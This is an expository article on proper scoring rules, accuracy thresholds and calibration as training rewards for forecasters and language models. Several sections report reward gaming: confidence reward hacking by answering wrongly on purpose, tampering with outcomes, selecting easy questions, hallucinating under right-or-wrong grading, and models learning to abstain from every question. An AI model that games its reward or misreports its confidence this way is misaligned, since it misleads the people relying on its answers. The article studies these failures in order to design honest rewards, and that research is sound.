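# Proper scoring rules and accuracy thresholds as rewards for learning agents

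## When can a reward for predictions be gamed?

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a stated probability based on what happened. Meteorologists have graded forecasts with scoring rules since the middle of the twentieth century, forecasting websites use them to rank members, and AI developers now use them as rewards when they train a system to state how sure it is. In each case, somebody wants good predictions but rewards high scores. If a high score doesn't require good predictions, a forecaster can game the reward, which means raising the expected reward by something other than better or more honest predictions.

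### Belief, report, outcome and reward

An agent, human or machine, has a belief about some event and reports a probability, a number or a whole distribution. Once the outcome is known, a formula computes the agent's reward from the report and the outcome.

Take a forecaster who believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. Write $p$ for this belief, $q$ for the probability the forecaster reports, and $y$ for the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it stays dry). The reward is $S(q,y)$. Nobody knows tonight what it will be, but the forecaster can average it over the two possible outcomes, weighting each by its believed probability:

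$$S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

This average is the expected reward. Whether honesty pays depends on which $q$ makes it largest.

*Scoring Rules*, a chapter of class notes on forecasting by Zhang and Ding, begins with two formulas that look reasonable but fail. The first is a bet at even odds, in which the forecaster gains a point for calling the event correctly and loses a point for calling it wrongly. A forecaster who correctly believes 60% every time and one who always believes 100% place the same bets, so no number of bets will tell them apart. The second formula rewards the forecaster with the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a report of 0.9 earns 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. If the rain forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports $q$, the expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, or $0.3 + 0.4q$. This increases with $q$, so the forecaster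 does best by claiming a certainty they don't have. Reporting 1 earns 0.70 on average, while reporting 0.7 earns 0.58.

A human forecaster might notice this and cheat deliberately, but a learning system comes to misreport through training alone. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts so that better-rewarded outputs become more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) states the aim for a language model as the highest expected reward over the training questions, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the product as a model whose outputs have high reward on average. Suppose a system sees many evenings with the same clouds, 70% of which lead to rain, and at first reports all sorts of probabilities. Under the formula above, reports near 1 receive more reward on average than reports near 0.7. Each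 adjustment makes the high reports a little more common, and if training goes on long enough the system reports 1, without ever having held a belief of 0.7 and decided to hide it.

"Belief" is a slightly awkward word for such a system, and is most usefully read as how often the event occurs given the information the system can use. Damani and colleagues similarly note that, in question answering, a model's answer is either right or wrong once written, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which.

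### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the agent's actual belief, so $S(p;p) \ge S(q;p)$ for every belief $p$ and every report $q$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives these definitions for forecasts of any kind, including whole distributions, and writes scores as rewards, so higher is better. Much of the later literature uses penalties instead, so a reward of −0.21 becomes a penalty of 0.21.

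Two strictly proper rules come up constantly. The Brier score, as a reward, is minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(q,y) = -(q-y)^2.$$

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened:

$$S_{\log}(q,y) = y\log q + (1-y)\log(1-q).$$

The Brier score ranges from −1 to 0. The logarithmic score is also never positive, but it has no lower bound, so an agent that assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives minus infinity.

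An accuracy threshold instead gives a fixed reward if the prediction falls on the correct side of a cutoff or within a tolerance band (such as two degrees of the actual temperature), and nothing otherwise. For the rain forecast, a threshold rule might give a reward of 1 if the report is above 0.5 and it rains, or below 0.5 and it stays dry. The table shows the expected reward for five possible reports under this rule and the other three, for the forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7. Logarithms are natural.

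| Report | Pays the stated probability | Accuracy threshold at 0.5 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.37 | −0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The honest report scores strictly best only in the last two columns. Showing that this holds for every belief, not just 0.7, requires a proof that uses the shape of the two formulas. In the threshold column, no report beats the honest one, so the rule is proper. But reports of 0.6, 0.9 and 1 do equally well, so it is not strictly proper, and an agent has no incentive to choose the honest report over these. Gneiting and Raftery also classify the general version, the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper.

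The most common reward for training language models to reason is a binary correctness reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of any confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance earns no more than an error, so the model does best by always guessing.

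Some systems state no figure, and their confidence lies in the probabilities with which they pick each answer. Rewarding accuracy actively distorts that confidence. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among listed options, observes that the expected reward is then the probability on the correct option, and that it is largest when all the probability sits on one option. In the rain example, a system that answers "rain" with probability $q$ and "dry" otherwise is right with probability $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, the same formula that made a report of 1 the best one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that training of this kind aims at accuracy and should be expected to produce an overconfident model.

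The worry about gaming predates these systems. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, saw forecasters tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than what the weather will do. He proposed the squared-error score to prevent this in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The logarithmic score goes back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. It is less clear who first had the general idea of properness. Gneiting and Raftery trace it at least to Good, whereas Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp. Leonard Savage then made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. His paper on drawing out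 personal probabilities appeared posthumously in December 1971. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on the paper's closing section, relates it to at least ten years of discussion between Savage and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People often ask for calibration, which sounds simpler than a proper score. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster says 0.7. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts that fell well short of this, with rain on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 0.8 or more.

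The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that proved right, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $N$ is the number of forecasts, and acc and conf are the share correct and the average confidence within the group. Damani and colleagues use ten groups. One model they tested was trained with a binary correctness reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages of text. It answered 63.0% correctly and had an ECE of 0.37. The accuracy and ECE add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty on every question.

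The model was already far too confident before training, when it was right 39.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.53. The harm from training is clearer on six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed but the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

A low ECE, however, is easy to get. In a small example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who forecast 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that forecasts taken from the long-run climate record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is.

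The Brier score does distinguish the constant forecast from the actual forecasts. The original version is a penalty that counts rain and no rain separately, so it is twice the modern figure. On that version, the constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42 and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. As modern rewards, these are −0.21 and about −0.095. The actual forecasts earned more because they put high probabilities on wet days and low ones on dry days. Brier himself said that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster moved towards 0 or 1.

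### Four ways to earn more without predicting better

An agent can game a reward for predictions in several ways, whether it seeks a higher reward or training selects for behavior that earns one. It can misreport its beliefs, choose easier questions, or deliberately answer a question wrongly and then predict that its answer is wrong. It can also exploit how scores are added over time or compared with rivals' scores, or change the outcome or its measurement. Properness ensures only that misreporting doesn't raise the expected score. The inequality $S(p;p) \ge S(q;p)$ compares different reports on one fixed question, using a single score and the same probability $p$ on both sides. It doesn't cover an agent that can change the question, the probability, or how its scores are combined or compared.

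A forecaster rewarded for its average score can raise that average by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster whose average Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ below one half, should skip every question whose probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. With an average reward of −0.09, for instance, the forecaster should skip questions with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Tomorrow's rain is one of these, since an honest report of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average. A report of 0.6 would lower this forecaster's average whether or not it rains, because even the better outcome earns only −0.16. The forecaster is honest on every question it answers, but the ones it skips may be those on which somebody needed help.

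An agent can also game the reward when it writes an answer and then rates its own confidence in it. If the Brier score on that confidence were the whole reward, the agent could write something absurd, state a confidence of 0, and receive 0, the highest possible score. Answering wrongly on purpose, or giving up, so that a low stated confidence proves right is called confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues raise the possibility to show that their own reward, which also rewards correctness, avoids it. A later paper, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), notes that Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that could be gamed this way, but showed no concrete evidence of it happening in practical datasets. The later paper reports finding it in such datasets.

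Combining proper scores can produce an improper one. Meteorologists often convert a forecaster's average score into a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest improvement possible. According to Gneiting and Raftery, skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, evaluates its members with the Brier score, but Sempere and Lawsen prove that its overall scoring is improper because a forecaster with correct beliefs can sometimes do better by entering a much higher probability than they believe.

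Competition between forecasters creates more ways to game a reward. Suppose a prize goes to the best score on tomorrow's rain and everyone else reports 0.7. A forecaster who also believes 0.7 can only tie by reporting it, but wins outright with probability 0.7 by reporting 1. A forecaster scored against the crowd can also submit bad forecasts from puppet accounts. Misleading rivals works too, at least in principle. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on the betting market PredictIt, before closing at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected a hoax and thought that moving the market was probably a secondary motive.

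An agent can also game the reward by changing the outcome. A forecaster with access to the rain gauge can pour water into it, report 1 and collect a Brier reward of 0, whereas an honest forecast without the water would have earned −0.21 on average. The report of 1 is also honest, because the forecaster expects the gauge to show rain. If people act on forecasts, a forecaster can change the outcome without tampering. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, different forecasts about Ebola may provoke different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths, and the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate. An agent rewarded only for accuracy would gain from whichever forecast made the epidemic easiest to predict.

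## What do accuracy thresholds teach an agent to do?

An accuracy threshold rewards an agent when its prediction comes true or comes close enough. The agent does best by giving the report most likely to fall on the right side of the threshold or within the accepted range. The agent's belief determines which report that is. The report may be far from what the agent expects to happen, and it usually reveals little about how sure the agent is.

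### The right side of 50%

Under the threshold rule for rain, which has its line at one half, an agent with belief $p$ expects a reward of $p$ from any report above the line and $1-p$ from any report below it. An agent that believes 0.51 expects 0.51 whether it reports 0.51 or 0.99, and an agent that believes 0.99 expects 0.99 from either report. The first might therefore report 0.99 and the second 0.51 without lowering their expected rewards. Someone who reads the two reports learns only that both beliefs were above one half.

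Training with an accuracy threshold pushes a learning system's reports to the correct side of the threshold, but no further. Where they end up on that side depends on what the system reported before training and on what else the training changed.

Moving the threshold does not by itself change the belief at which a forecaster switches sides. Suppose someone wants to know whether the chance of rain is above 0.8, and so gives a reward of 1 for a report above 0.8 when it rains and for a report below 0.8 when it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 expects a reward of 0.7 from a report above the threshold and 0.3 from one below it, and so reports more than 0.8. The forecaster still switches at a belief of 0.5, and the rule is now improper because the honest report of 0.7 has a lower expected reward than a false one. To move the switch to 0.8, the two mistakes must have different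 penalties. If the penalty is $a$ for a wrong report above the threshold and $b$ for a wrong report below it, reporting above is better when $(1-p)a < pb$, which means $p > a/(a+b)$. A switch at 0.8 therefore requires $a$ to be four times $b$.

### A fixed tolerance band

When the prediction is a number, the usual threshold is a tolerance. The agent reports $r$ and receives 1 if the outcome $Y$ is within a distance $w$, so its expected reward is

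$$P(r-w \le Y \le r+w).$$

The best report is the center of the band of width $2w$ that holds the most probability.

Suppose a clinic will see 10, 20 or 22 patients tomorrow, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an agent is rewarded if its report is within 2 of the actual number. Any report from 20 to 22 covers both of the higher outcomes and is rewarded 60% of the time. A report from 8 to 12 covers only the lowest outcome and is rewarded 40% of the time. The mean, 16.6, may well be the number the clinic wanted for its budget, but reporting it is never rewarded because no possible outcome is within 2 of it. The same is true of every report between 12 and 18, so an agent that starts in that range receives zero on every attempt and has no indication of which way to move.

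The best report also changes with the tolerance, even if the belief stays the same. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent should report about 10. With a tolerance of 5, it should report 15, which covers both 10 and 20 and earns the reward 70% of the time. With a tolerance of 6, it should report 16, which always earns the reward.

This matters little if the agent's belief has a single peak and is symmetric around it, since the center of the best band is then also the mean and the median. It matters more when the belief is lopsided. For example, an agent might believe that a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, where short waits are the most common and a few are very long. The four-minute band with the most probability runs from 0 to 4, so under a tolerance of 2 minutes the best report is 2. That report earns the reward 33% of the time, against 15% for a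 report of the mean. If the mean rose to an hour, the best report would still be 2 minutes.

### A percentage tolerance

A percentage tolerance lets the agent control how wide a range of outcomes counts as accurate. With a tolerance of 10%, a report of 10 covers outcomes from 9 to 11, while a report of 20 covers outcomes from 18 to 22, a range twice as wide. Many people prefer a percentage tolerance because an error of 2 matters less on a forecast of 1,000 than on a forecast of 10.

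Suppose an agent earns a reward when the outcome falls within 10% of its report, and every value between 10 and 20 is equally likely. An honest summary would be 15, which covers 13.5 to 16.5 and earns the reward 30% of the time. The agent can do better by raising its report to about 18.2, where the band runs from 16.4 to 20 and the agent earns the reward 36% of the time. If the 10% is measured against the outcome instead of the report, the best report is 18, which is still above the honest summary and has the same 36% chance of reward.

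Rewarding an agent with minus the mean absolute percentage error, a common related measure, creates the opposite bias. This measure divides the size of each miss by the actual outcome and averages the results. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that the best report is the median after dividing each outcome's probability by the outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives small outcomes more weight, which pulls the report below the ordinary median. If every value between 10 and 20 is equally likely, the best report is about 14.1 instead of 15. For the clinic, the outcome of 10 gets 58% of the new weight, so the best report is 10, although the ordinary median is 20.

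The two rewards have different effects because they treat large misses differently. Under the percentage error, a report of 20 when the outcome is 10 is a 100% error, but a report of 10 when the outcome is 20 is only a 50% error, so reporting low is safer. Under a tolerance, all misses are penalized equally, so only the advantage of a wider band remains.

The table gives the best report for the clinic under each reward. The last two rows are for comparison.

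| Reward | Best report | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 40% |
| Within 2 | 20 to 22 | 60% |
| Within 5 | 15 | 70% |
| Within 6 | 16 | 100% |
| Within 20% of the report | 18.3 to 25 | 60% |
| Minus the absolute percentage error | 10 | – |
| Minus the absolute error | 20 (the median) | – |
| Minus the squared error | 16.6 (the mean) | – |

Under the 20% tolerance, an agent that is certain there will be no more than 22 patients can still report 25 without losing any reward.

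### Finley's tornadoes

Thresholds cause a different problem when the event is rare. In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. These are the counts usually given for it:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

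Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. The difference of 44 comes entirely from the 100 times Finley forecast a tornado. Changing those forecasts to "no tornado" corrects 72 mistakes and creates 28.

Yet Finley's warnings were clearly informative. A tornado followed 28% of them and only 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning. But because 28% is still below one half, a reward for accuracy gives no credit for distinguishing a 28% chance from a 0.9% chance, and an agent trained on that reward would learn never to warn of a tornado.

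The Brier score would have distinguished the two. If Finley had stated 0.28 with each warning and 0.009 otherwise, his average reward would have been about −0.015, against −0.018 for a permanent forecast of zero. This slightly overstates how well he would have done, since he couldn't have known those frequencies in advance.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A binary correctness reward makes guessing a better choice for a language model than abstaining (declining to answer). Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns the reward about once in 365 attempts, while abstaining always earns 0.

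Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is why models still hallucinate, or produce confident, plausible falsehoods. Their argument has two parts, the first about pretraining and the second about rewards. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. They show that the model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would err in classifying statements as valid or invalid. Facts with no pattern behind them are hard to classify unless they recur in the training text. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

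Later stages of training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain. According to the second part of the argument, they have not fully done so because developers compare models, and choose between training methods, by accuracy on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes. There are finitely many possible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them, so at least one has a positive chance of being right. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than the zero for abstaining.

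They then looked at ten influential tests from four leaderboards, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses other language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

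A model can score higher on accuracy than another while giving almost four times as many wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. When researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and scored 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first test because it abstained more often, not because it knew less.

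### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues favor is an old one. The engineer C. K. Chow analyzed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970, and many school exams subtract marks for wrong answers. One first chooses a confidence $t$ above which the model should answer. A correct answer then earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model that believes its answer is right with probability $p$ expects

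$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, while an answer with an 80% chance is worth 0.2. Giving 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, since the two scales differ only by a shift and a stretch.

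Stating the penalty in the question is new, and Kalai and colleagues call it an open rubric. It lets a model guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, deducted 4 points per error without telling the systems. That penalty sets the threshold for answering at 80% confidence, but because the systems didn't know about it, the study measures their default behavior and not whether they can adjust to the stakes.

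In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested on four leading models whether stating the scoring rubric would make a simple safeguard worth adopting. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rubric, the safeguard reduced accuracy for all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 per error, it raised the average score for all four, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. The safeguard also improved scores when the rubric stated that there was no penalty for errors, but in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

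Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer was not enough to make them answer sensibly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by refusing every question. They overestimated their chance of being right.

The penalty still sets an accuracy threshold, but at $t$ instead of one half. If a model answers at $t=0.75$, we learn only that its confidence is above 0.75, and it could be 0.76 or 0.99.

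### Objections

The causal claim is the weakest part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they don't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. A leaderboard can influence which models a company releases without being used in their training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which finds that four other popular tests give no credit for abstaining, distinguishes between using a test to select among finished models and using it as a training reward. The score directly affects the model only in the second case.

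Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to determine whether models invent citations because training rewards it or because they lack knowledge, using 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in versions that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in those trained further. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. One would expect this if training had rewarded answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting data, that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven,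 and that settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

The incentive explanation first circulated in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In their reply, *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject it altogether and argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of text, has no representation of what it does and doesn't know, and cannot withhold an answer. They report that an external checker, which compares claims with a database and blocks those it cannot confirm, prevented all false answers in their tests.

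However, the success of an external checker doesn't show that incentives fail, and the SimpleQA figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, its rate of correct answers was 5.8 percentage points lower than in the run in which it guessed, but its rate of wrong answers was 55.9 points lower. Some signal in the model therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, denies that hallucinations are inevitable because a model can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov's position is easier to defend if they mean only that a penalty adds no knowledge, since a model that stops guessing someone's birthday still doesn't know the date.

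Tangermann's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* also reports a commercial objection. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, holds that AI companies would have no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. That would explain why a better test might go unused, but it isn't an argument against the test.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model may learn to refuse everything when developers use the penalty as a training reward. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, and it earns 1 point for each correct answer and loses 3 for each error. Answering every question then loses an average of 0.6 points per question, so a general reluctance to answer raises the reward. If this reluctance affects all questions, the model also stops answering those it would have got right.

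Once a model has stopped answering, it has trouble starting again. If it answers with probability $\sigma$, the push from the reward is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when it answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers often add a second push towards the model's original behavior, but Che and colleagues show that this shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −0.6 towards 0, so training appears to be going well. They also find that a common way of rescaling rewards can move the confidence threshold for answering from $t$ back to one half once answers become rare.

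In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered. Their theorem assumes that the questions share one limited signal of confidence, and its strictest version does not cover ordinary transformers. The collapse is also avoidable in practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

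Finally, a penalty magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match grader may reject a valid answer that is missing from its list. If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers and the penalty is 3, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. The paper also notes that some wrong answers are common misconceptions rather than guesses. A model that is confident in a misconception will answer regardless of the penalty.

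Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

### When a threshold is good enough

Thresholds are popular because they are easy to explain and because a computer can often check the result by comparing two strings or running a test. They also work well when the aim is just to get more answers right. Even Damani and colleagues call the binary correctness reward "simple and effective for improving accuracy". Under this reward, a model also can never gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

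A threshold is also adequate when the forecast is used for only one fixed decision and the reward sets the threshold at the right probability. Suppose that Finley's readers used his forecasts only to decide whether to take shelter, and that a missed tornado was ten times as bad as a false alarm. Taking shelter would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a tornado exceeded 1 in 11, or about 9%. The chance was 28% when Finley forecast a tornado, which is above that threshold, and 0.9% when he didn't, which is below it. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed tornado as 10, the total loss is 72 + 230 = 302 for his forecasts and 510 for never forecasting a tornado. These readers wouldn't have needed to know whether the chance was 28% or 90%, because they would have taken shelter either way.

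The same applies to a tolerance band if the task itself has a tolerance. A machined part either fits or doesn't, so an error of 3 millimeters may be no worse than an error of 1 millimeter.

But forecasts tend to have more than one reader. A farmer who would move a herd only if the chance of a tornado were above 40% couldn't use a warning designed for people who act at 9%, and would need the probability itself. One way to serve both is to average the penalties over many values of $t$. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that this produces a proper scoring rule.

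## Why does a proper scoring rule make honesty pay?

A strictly proper rule, unlike an accuracy threshold, gives an agent a lower expected reward whenever the agent reports a probability other than the one it believes. A few lines of calculus prove this for the Brier and logarithmic scores, whatever the belief.

### Two proofs

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. The Brier score gives it $-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $-q^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

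$$S(q;p) = -p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

Differentiating with respect to the report gives

$$\frac{dS}{dq} = 2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q).$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report $q$ is positive when $q$ is below the belief $p$ and negative when it is above. The expected reward therefore rises until $q=p$ and then falls, so the honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected reward.

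Multiplying out the expected reward also shows how much a false report costs:

$$S(q;p) = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from the agent's uncertainty about the event, and the report doesn't affect it. The second is the squared difference between the report and the agent's belief. For the rain forecaster, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.2², or 0.04, from −0.21 to −0.25.

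For the logarithmic score, the expected reward is $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on whether the report is below or above the belief. The cost of a false report is now

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 costs about 0.15.

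### Smoothness is not enough

Replacing a threshold with a smooth formula doesn't necessarily make honest reporting optimal. The linear score, for example, rewards an agent with the probability it gave to what happened. If the agent believes $p$ and reports $q$, its expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, whose derivative with respect to $q$ is $2p-1$. This derivative doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected reward rises or falls at a constant rate until the report reaches 0 or 1. An agent that believes 0.51 should therefore report 1, and an agent that believes 0.49 should report 0.

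The negative absolute error, $-|q-y|$, equals the linear score minus 1, so it has the same fault. Levinstein (2017) gives an example in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. An agent that reports 1/3 for each color is off by 2/3 on the color drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total error of 4/3. An agent that reports 0 for all three colors has a total error of 1, whichever ball is drawn. The second agent scores better, even though one of the colors is certain to be drawn and so its probabilities can't all be right.

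Changing a proper scoring rule can make it improper. Levinstein also considers the ordinary distance between the reports and the truth, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. An agent that believes 0.9 in an event and 0.1 in its opposite expects an error of about 0.25 if it reports those numbers, and 0.14 if it reports 1 and 0. Taking the square root therefore rewards exaggeration. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report.

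### The convex curve behind every proper rule

A general test for properness is easiest to see on a graph. Let $G(p)=S(p;p)$ be the expected reward of an honest agent with belief $p$. For the Brier score, $G(p)=-p(1-p)$, a curve that falls from 0 at $p=0$ to −0.25 at $p=1/2$, then rises back to 0 at $p=1$.

A report of 0.9 earns −0.81 if the event doesn't happen and −0.01 if it does. If the report stays at 0.9 while the belief varies, the expected reward plotted against the belief is a straight line, from −0.81 at a belief of 0 to −0.01 at a belief of 1. Every report has a line like this, so an agent choosing a report is choosing a line. At a belief of 0.7, the line for 0.9 has a height of −0.25, while the curve for honest reports has a height of −0.21.

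If the rule is proper, none of these lines can rise above the curve, since a false report would then have a higher expected score than an honest one. The line for a report of 0.9 must meet the curve at a belief of 0.9, where the report is honest, so it is tangent to the curve there. A curve that never dips below its tangents is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. So every proper rule has a convex $G$, and the expected score lost by misreporting is the vertical gap, at the agent's true belief, between the curve and the tangent at the false report.

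The argument also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve, and reward the agent according to the tangent at its report:

$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

The result is a proper rule. It is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches, because each tangent then touches the curve at only one point.

McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 stated versions of this theorem for events with finitely many outcomes, although Savage described his formula as "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery prove it for forecasts of any kind. Their version requires expected rewards to be finite, except that a false report may have an expected reward of minus infinity. This happens under the logarithmic score when an agent gives zero probability to something it believes possible.

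The reward with a threshold at one half can be graphed the same way. An honest agent's expected reward is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, whose graph is a V made of two straight lines. All reports above one half correspond to the right-hand line, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

The linear score also has a convex honest curve, $p^2+(1-p)^2$, but it isn't proper because its lines aren't tangent to that curve. At a belief of 0.7 the curve has a slope of 0.8, but the line for a report of 0.7 has a slope of only 0.4, so it crosses the curve. If we keep the curve and replace each line with the tangent at that report, the reward becomes $1-2(1-q)^2$ when the event happens and $1-2q^2$ when it doesn't, which is 1 plus twice the Brier score.

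### A proper rule as an average over decisions

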